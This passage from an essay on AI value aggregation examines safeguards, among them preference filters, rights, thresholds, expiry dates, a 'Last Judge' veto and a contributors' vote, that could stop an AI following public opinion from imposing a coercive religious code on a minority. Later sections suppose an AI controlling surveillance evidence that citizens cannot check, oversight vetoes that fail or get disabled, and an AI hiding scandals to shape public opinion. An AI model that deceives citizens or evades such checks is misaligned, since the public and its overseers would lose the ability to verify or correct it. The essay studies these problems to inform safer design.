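The condition works best against cruelty. It is weaker against the common code, because a believer who wants heresy punished for the heretic's own good could sincerely call this concern for his well-being. The first part of Cederborg's rule would then count her preference. Keeping only the second part would exclude it, since the heretic wouldn't approve. Most ordinary kindness would still count, because most people are glad to be helped, but infants and others who can't give or refuse approval would lose the benefit of other people's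 concern.

It is also unclear which preferences are "about" Steve. A wish to ban his religion doesn't mention him, but it affects him as much as a wish that does. If the condition covers all preferences that affect him, almost every public decision would need his approval.

### Whether the safeguards are fair to people who want order

Perhaps a third of Americans lean towards authoritarian order, and all of these safeguards would give some of their preferences less influence than other people's. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the basic objection to Dworkin, arguing that counting external preferences still counts each person's preferences once, so it isn't double counting. Leaving them out, he said, is undercounting and denies equal concern to the people who hold them.

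Dworkin later said that "double counting" was only meant to summarize his argument. His fuller argument is that utilitarianism rests on treating people as equals, so it can't be neutral towards a Nazi whose political theory says that some people's wishes matter less. Chang doesn't find this decisive, because a utilitarian could consistently think the Nazi wrong and still count his preferences. But the utilitarian would then be acting as a kind of political pollster, sacrificing some people's interests to satisfy preferences based on beliefs he considers false. Chang thinks this is a good reason to exclude such preferences.

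A supporter of the code could answer that the designers have built their own political theory into the machine. She would be right, and the filter's defenders should acknowledge that it is not neutral between her view and a liberal's.

Their best reply is that the limits also protect her. A liberal majority may want to correct traditional families, and a consistent rule would stop that too. Goodin uses the term "reciprocal forbearance" for this kind of bargain, in which people accept limits on their own preferences in exchange for the same limits on others'. He admits that it doesn't cover minorities so weak that the majority will never need their restraint. The 15 are probably such a minority, so protecting them depends on the majority's principles rather than its interests.

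People who value unity also object that order and shared customs are goods that many would defend after long thought. A ceremony means little if nobody else comes, so the wish for one is partly a preference about others. Dworkin's filter would count a woman's wish to attend but not her wish that the whole town attend. Treating the second wish like a desire to punish heretics seems plainly mistaken. Rights work better here because they can rule out forced attendance and still let the town fund the ceremony.

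Of these safeguards, rights probably require the smallest concession from people who want order. They prohibit compulsion in a few areas and leave everyone's preferences at full weight elsewhere, while Dworkin's filter removes some of a person's deepest convictions from every decision.

### A strict village

Suppose 300 adults start a religious village and all agree to strict rules about dress, the Sabbath and what they read. Each wants to follow the rules and wants the others to follow them too.

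Dworkin's filter would ignore the second wish, although everyone in the village shares it. This is an ordinary case of Sen's conflict, which Chang would resolve by giving a unanimous preference priority over the filter, so the village could have its rules. Harsanyi's filter would remove nothing, because nobody bears anyone ill will. Under Cederborg's rule, the preferences count because the people they concern approve. A safeguard based on rights would forbid the village's rules unless its members can waive those rights.

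Five years later, a woman named Leah wants to read forbidden books. The community is no longer unanimous, so Chang's exception doesn't apply and Dworkin's filter protects her. Cederborg's rule also protects her, unless her neighbors' wish to stop her counts as concern for her soul. If rights can be waived, the result depends on whether she can take back the rights she gave up. If she can't, she still lives under a common code. The obvious solution is to let her break the rules or leave, while the others keep their way of life.

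But if Leah leaves, she may lose her home, her work and her family's company. She might say she approves of the rules because she can't bear that loss. None of these safeguards distinguishes such approval from genuine approval. The villagers could fairly reply that people must be free to choose their company, and that an AI would be imposing its own code if it forced her relatives to keep seeing her.

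### The village's children

Unlike the founders, their children did not choose the rules. Parents' wishes about how a child should dress, pray and learn are preferences about another person's life, so Dworkin's filter, taken literally, would remove them all. That would leave only a six-year-old's own preferences and whatever default the designers had supplied, which few people of any political view would accept. Harsanyi's filter would keep the preferences of loving parents, however strict they are.

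Under Cederborg's rule, most parents' wishes would count as concern for the child's well-being. So would the wishes of millions of strangers who think the child should have a different education. If the AI added up all these wishes, the strangers would outvote the parents. The rule determines which preferences count, but not how much weight a parent's preferences should have compared with an outsider's.

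Asking whether the child would approve doesn't settle the matter either. The same boy might grow up grateful for the village's discipline if raised there, and horrified by it if raised elsewhere. To consult the adult he would become, an AI would first have to choose his upbringing, which is the decision it was trying to make. Sen and Williams make the related point that a person may fail to desire freedom because of inexperience or social conditioning.

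Rights come closest to a workable answer, although the parents' right to raise their child conflicts here with the child's right to live his own life later. Designers could leave most decisions to the parents but guarantee the child protection from violence, enough education to live outside the village, and the freedom to leave as an adult. The villagers might object even to this. If schooling shows children another life and half of them choose it, the village may not last another generation, and its founders would see little difference between that outcome and a law against their religion.

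## Safeguards of timing, thresholds and vetoes

Designers can also leave people's preferences as they are and regulate the procedure that turns them into rules. Such safeguards work best against the extra demand for order that arises when people feel threatened, because they can delay decisions until a scare has passed. They do less to limit demand from the 43 people in a hundred who want the common code of dress, worship and speech even in calm years.

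### Asking more than once

An AI that consults people only once inherits whatever mood they are in that month. Suppose it instead averages four consultations, and that a scare brings both activation and conversion.

| Consultations held during a scare | Average vote, code to freedom | Average sum of strengths, code to freedom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 to 57 | 43 to 87 |
| One | 46.25 to 53.75 | 55 to 83.75 |
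| Two | 49.5 to 50.5 | 67 to 80.5 |
| Three | 52.75 to 47.25 | 79 to 77.25 |
| Four | 56 to 44 | 91 to 74 |

Under either rule, the code passes only if at least three of the four consultations fall during a scare. If the designers required a majority in all four, a single consultation held outside a scare would block it.

It is hard for a designer to tell which periods are calm. A change of president was enough to swing Republicans' support for a rule-bending leader, without an obvious warning such as a bombing. Normative threat may also last for years. A person who changed her mind after an epidemic could object to the averaging, because it gives weight to opinions she held before she knew how bad an epidemic could be.

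A stricter safeguard is to forbid some decisions while the danger lasts. Albert and Roznai point out in *Emergency Unamendability* that constitutions can bar their own amendment during an emergency. This stops leaders from exploiting the crisis, but it also stops them from adapting the constitution to deal with it. Similarly, an AI that couldn't change any rule during an epidemic would be dangerous because it couldn't adapt.

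The difference between conversion and activation suggests a compromise. Frightened converts mostly want measures against the danger itself, so the AI could adopt those at once, for a limited time. It would postpone changes to the rules on worship, schooling or marriage, because an attack gives no obvious reason for them. Somebody would still have to declare when the emergency starts and ends, and anyone who liked the existing rules on worship would have a reason to prolong the emergency.

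### Whether expiry dates work

If a restriction lapses unless people renew it, a scare alone can't make it permanent. Legislatures have included such expiry dates, called sunset clauses, in many emergency laws.

The main argument for sunset provisions is that a power expires unless Congress renews it. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, explains that a permanent American security power continues until Congress repeals it, and a president who wants to keep the power can veto the repeal. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the power has an expiry date, a simple majority can end it by declining to renew it.

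Lauenroth compares the 2001 authorization of military force, which has no expiry date, with Section 702, a surveillance power that Congress must periodically renew. The Obama administration later applied the 2001 authorization to the Islamic State while Congress avoided voting on a new one. After revelations that people in the FBI had misused Section 702, Congress extended it for only four months, argued until the deadline, and renewed it in April 2024 just after it had expired. The expiry date forced a public debate, but Congress kept the power.

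Elsewhere, few legislators have debated renewals. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, only four members of the House of Lords spoke in 2003 on whether Britain should keep its power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, and one of them was the minister proposing renewal. In 2006, thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing the power that replaced it. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* reports that in October 2016 the House of Commons approved another five years of restrictions on terrorism suspects without debate. In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) did not expect the expiry date on the Australian intelligence service's questioning and detention powers to produce a better debate.

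Canada is a partial exception. Its 2001 Anti-terrorism Act set some investigative powers to expire shortly after the end of 2006, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament*. Parliament let them lapse in 2007 but brought them back in 2013.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that expiry dates make matters worse, because legislators who worry about a harsh law accept it as temporary and then nobody seriously reconsiders it. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) also observes that these clauses help controversial laws pass by reassuring critics, though it generally regards them as useful. The same could happen with the common code. After an attack like the Manchester bombing, it would have about 48 supporters. If three opponents would tolerate it for a year, the expiry date would give it a majority.

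An AI could avoid some of these failures. It could poll the whole population at every expiry, so renewal wouldn't depend on thirteen people turning up. If support had fallen back from 56 to 43, the code would lapse. But Berman also blames the president's outsized role in counterterrorism policy, and an AI could have a similar role. If it ran the surveillance, it would be the main source of evidence on whether the danger had passed, and citizens would have trouble checking what it told them.

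Short terms help only if renewal is a real decision. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, and a minister must get fresh approval for any new ones, as a speaker told the UK Parliament. Temple University describes a common "exit problem", in which the law precisely defines how an emergency begins but leaves renewal open-ended.

### Shifting the values on purpose

If consultations follow a fixed schedule, everyone knows when a scare would be most useful to someone trying to sway the result. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) catalogs the ways someone could bias a system that follows society's values. Baum defines manipulation as any action that moves the result in the actor's favor. This includes honest persuasion, so some manipulation is good under his definition.

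The methods of manipulation correspond to designers' choices about standing, measurement and aggregation. An insider could admit only allies, ask loaded questions or divide people into convenient groups, as politicians do when they gerrymander districts. Outsiders can hack the system, deceive its designers or change the population it consults. Baum imagines two countries, one that spends its money on AI research and one that spends it on weapons. The first builds an AI that will follow the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everybody in the first, and the AI adopts the survivors' values.

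Inventing a threat is a milder method, but a single scare would often fail. Even a real attack like the Manchester bombing would leave the code just short of a majority, and an invented danger would probably raise support less, unless people believed in it for a long time. It could still produce a majority where opinion was almost evenly divided, or win approval for surveillance or detention aimed at the invented enemy.

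A sum of strengths is vulnerable to a different campaign, one that spreads stories of corrupt leaders and collapsing values. Such stories might activate the code's supporters without converting anyone. In the illustration, the stories alone would not pass the code, but adding a physical scare would.

Other methods work without a scare. Changing one word in a question, as in the experiments that replaced "child" with "girl", can move answers much further than any bombing is likely to. Intimidation could also work in a calm year. If the 15 people whom the code would punish were too frightened to take part, it would pass by 43 votes to 42. It would pass by the same margin if the strengths of people's preferences were added up, because the strong preferences of those 15 people, which had protected them, would not be counted.

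Consulting people repeatedly protects somewhat against a single scare, but not against a biased question or the omission of a minority. Extrapolation might help with propaganda, since people who knew more would presumably see through it. Baum suggests that systems that extrapolate may avoid this weakness to propaganda but face other forms of manipulation. Extrapolating the views of those who remain also can't restore the views of people who have been killed or excluded.

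Designers also need a standard for telling education from propaganda. Baum argues that they can't take this standard from society's aggregate values, because manipulation affects those values too. As one remedy, he considers a hybrid AI that would mainly try to maximize how well people's lives feel to them, and would follow social choice where this didn't reduce well-being much. If punishing the 15 caused them great misery, the AI would refuse to do it, whatever the result of the vote. But its designers would have chosen the theory of well-being themselves, and a believer who puts salvation above happiness would have good reason to reject it.

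### What a two-thirds rule does

A two-thirds rule would stop the code even after the scare, because 56 supporters are 11 short of the 67 needed. A campaign starting from 43 supporters would have to convert 24 more people, well beyond the 14-point shift that appears to be the upper limit in the British data. Activation would make no difference, because the rule counts only how many people support the code.

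The rule also gives some protection against manipulation. If intimidation kept the 15 targets from taking part in a calm year, the code's 43 supporters would be only 51 percent of participants. After the 13 conversions they would be 56 out of 85, or 65.9 percent, which is one convert short of the threshold.

A threshold is a much weaker safeguard where the preference is common. In India, 67 percent approve of an unchecked leader, which would satisfy a two-thirds rule even without a scare, so a threshold designed for one population may be useless in another.

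The bigger problem is that a two-thirds rule protects whatever is already in place. If a country already enforces the code, the code's 57 opponents are too few to repeal it. Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, adds that supermajority rules also reduce the size of the changes that pass. The code's supporters might then pursue it piece by piece, starting with a ban on a single garment that few people wear.

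One answer is to require a two-thirds majority to impose a restriction but only a simple majority to lift one. If restrictions also had an expiry date, the code would need 67 supporters at every renewal. Someone who values shared customs could fairly complain that her side must win two-thirds of the vote every time, while the other side needs just over a third to block renewal.

### Easier to prevent than to impose

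Yudkowsky builds a similar asymmetry into coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He would apply this asymmetry most strictly to wishes that present people can't understand. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

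The same reasoning applies to religion. If the AI predicted that wiser people would all follow one creed, it shouldn't impose that creed on people who can't yet see why, though it might still protect the creed's temples from demolition. This restraint would guard against errors in the extrapolation, which the other thresholds don't address.

But the asymmetry depends on how people describe a proposal. The code's supporters could say they are preventing blasphemy, while its opponents could say they are preventing persecution. Yudkowsky's higher bar for narrow futures partly addresses this, since a society with no blasphemy at all would be a narrow future.

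In the same text, however, he would let a strong enough win rewrite the whole process, so these rules might not bind the starting design. He reasons that compromise is itself a rule, and that people could hardly ever remove it if removing it required a compromise. He doesn't say how large the win must be. If 56 percent were enough, a majority of that size could abolish the two-thirds requirement and then pass the code, so the threshold would delay the code by only one round of voting.

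Designers can close this gap by making the threshold as hard to change as the rules it protects. They would then have to get the threshold right, which is the burden Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

### The Last Judge

Thresholds apply to individual proposals, while a veto can stop the whole system if its designers have overlooked something, including the possibility that most people would choose cruelty after reflection.

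Yudkowsky suggests appointing a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the future the AI predicts and answer yes or no before it acts. He would let the judge veto the outcome but not change it, since a judge with that power would be ruling the world. Arbital describes an extreme way to enforce this: the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer.

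That precaution responds to a moral hazard. Any check strong enough to catch a disaster also lets the person checking reject a future merely because she dislikes it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks building such an AI. If they had looked at its plans, they might have cancelled a good future because it contained no glorious deaths in battle, but if they had refused to look, a technical mistake could have destroyed them.

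Repeated attempts make the temptation worse. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three designs before they admit failure. Suppose each design independently has a 40 percent chance of producing a common code. A team that wanted the code, and rejected every result without one, would have a 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, chance of getting it. A team that hated the code could reject every result that had one, and would avoid it 94 percent of the time.

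A Last Judge would probably veto a hellish future but might well approve the code. The judge must accept or reject a whole future, and a decent person might accept one that ended disease and poverty but made 15 in every 100 people hide their religion. Familiarity could also mislead the judge. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000, and expects that interracial marriage would have appalled even most abolitionists. A judge today might likewise recoil from an unfamiliar freedom, yet be less alarmed by compulsory dress and worship because they are familiar from history.

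In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg examines a version in which the AI consults an extrapolated judge, a wiser model of a real person, and lists several ways it could fail. The switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it. Careful people might also disable it if it kept stopping the launch, they suspected a fault, and a rival was about to release something worse.

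The extrapolation could also contain the same mistake as the AI's goals. In Cederborg's example, a procedure meant to model a man called Steve produces a mind that knows it isn't human and feels it has no right to interfere with human plans, so it approves a future that Steve would have rejected. Steve doesn't object because he doesn't understand the flaw, and the AI has no reason to see one. Cederborg compares relying on such a judge to driving recklessly because the car has seatbelts, but isn't against having one.

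### The contributors' vote

Arbital offers a second veto, which goes to the people who helped build the AI. It runs in stages:

1. The AI works out what everyone on Earth would want after reflection.
2. It works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets them accept or reject the first result as a whole.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people that would use unchecked power without caring about others.
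4. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors' vote comes from a model of their considered wishes, so no living person sees the future and is tempted to bargain over it. The AI also removes strategic motives from the model. Contributors may reject a future only if it is too horrible to allow, not because they hope for a better one.

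This veto addresses the worry that most of humanity might prove selfish or cruel even after reflection. Its moral hazard comes from who the contributors are. If a company built the AI, its staff and investors could overrule billions of people, and a devout majority would reasonably see that as rule by a small secular elite. If an authoritarian government had paid for most of the work, its officials would have most of the votes. They could reject both a tolerant future and the fallback, and keep the country as it was.

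As with the extrapolated judge, one faulty method of extrapolation could affect both the proposal and the vote on it.

### Many systems instead of one

Designers can limit the damage from any single mistake by using several AIs, each following the values of one place. Suppose the hundred people live in five towns of 20, and each town votes on the code separately.

| Town | Supporters in calm times | Supporters after the scare |
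|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 16 |
| B | 12 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 56 |

In calm times, a national vote of all hundred people rejects the code, and 57 of them get the rules they want. If each town votes separately, A and B adopt the code and the others don't, so 69 people get the rules they want. But the 14 opponents in A and B must then live under a code that a national vote would have spared them.

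After the scare, a single national vote would put all 44 remaining opponents under the code, while separate local votes would put only 19 under it, in towns A, B and C. Local voting therefore protects people from a national majority created by fear, but exposes them to local majorities that exist even without a scare.

Small populations are also easier to tip. It takes eight converts to pass the code nationally but only three in town C. James Madison argued in 1787 that large republics are safer because they contain so many interests that one faction can rarely form a majority. The number of AI systems matters less if they aren't independent. Five AIs trained by one company on the same ratings might all make the same error.

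A right to leave would help the 19 only if another town admits them and they can afford to go. Family and work may keep people where they are, as they kept Leah in the strict village. If those who can leave town A do, the remaining opponents will have fewer allies at the next vote. But local variation gives people who value a shared way of life a place where most of their neighbors want to live as they do, which a national rule of tolerance doesn't provide.

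Some authority has to keep people free to leave their towns and stop towns from attacking each other. Yudkowsky imagines a future society with a few universal background rules, simple enough for people to learn, instead of an AI that arranges every detail of their lives. Such rules could guarantee the freedom to leave and let towns set their own customs. The rules would still have to be chosen, so every question about aggregation would still apply, though to far fewer decisions.

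### Lowering the threat

The safeguards so far would contain the demand for order without reducing it. Karen Stenner would reduce it by making people with the authoritarian predisposition feel less threatened. In her essay for HOPE not hate, she recommends more unifying institutions and rituals, less loud celebration of multiculturalism, and political processes with fewer choices and less noise. She also wants greater economic equality, which she describes as a kind of sameness everyone should be able to support.

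This remedy targets activation. If it worked, Ruth, the retired nurse, might keep her strict views on children for life without wanting the police to enforce them on adults. Many people would enjoy the rituals anyway, and nobody has to be punished for missing one.

Stenner's 2005 book went further, claiming that authoritarian people are "never more tolerant than when reassured and pacified by an autocratic culture". Dunn (2014), in *Authoritarianism and Intolerance Under Autocratic and Democratic Regimes*, tested this with surveys of 75,478 people in 75 countries. He measured authoritarian predisposition by the qualities respondents wanted in children, and tolerance by how many of six groups, including immigrants, homosexuals and heavy drinkers, they would accept as neighbors. He rated each country's democracy by its political freedoms and control of corruption.

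His model gives the following average tolerance, on a scale from 0 to 1. "More" and "less" mean one standard deviation above and below the mean.

| | Less democratic country (about Venezuela's level) | More democratic country (about France's level) |
|---|---|---|
| Less authoritarian people | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| More authoritarian people | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Authoritarian people were considerably more tolerant in the more democratic countries, the reverse of what Stenner's claim implies. But the gap in tolerance between them and everyone else was about four times as wide there. Dunn suggests that democracy exposes authoritarian people to more disagreement, which alarms them, but also teaches norms of tolerance, and that they are especially inclined to follow norms.

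The surveys, from around 1995 to 2005, compare different countries, so they can't show what would happen if one country became more or less pluralistic. Accepting someone as a neighbor also differs from letting him speak or worship freely. Dunn still accepts part of Stenner's warning for new democracies that become diverse quickly, before tolerance is the norm, though he says researchers should test it before anyone acts on it. His results are strong evidence against suppressing diversity to calm people down, but they have little bearing on her milder proposals, such as holding more ceremonies and sharing wealth more equally, which don't require silencing anyone.

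An AI with authority over public life could carry out Stenner's program more thoroughly than any government, but it would be changing the preferences it was about to measure. That is manipulation in Baum's sense, even if it is the good kind. Openly funding festivals and language classes seems acceptable, because citizens can see what the AI is doing and object. Hiding scandals so that people keep trusting their leaders would be much harder to defend. If the truth came out, people would learn that the authorities had deceived them, and that kind of failure activates the authoritarian predisposition.
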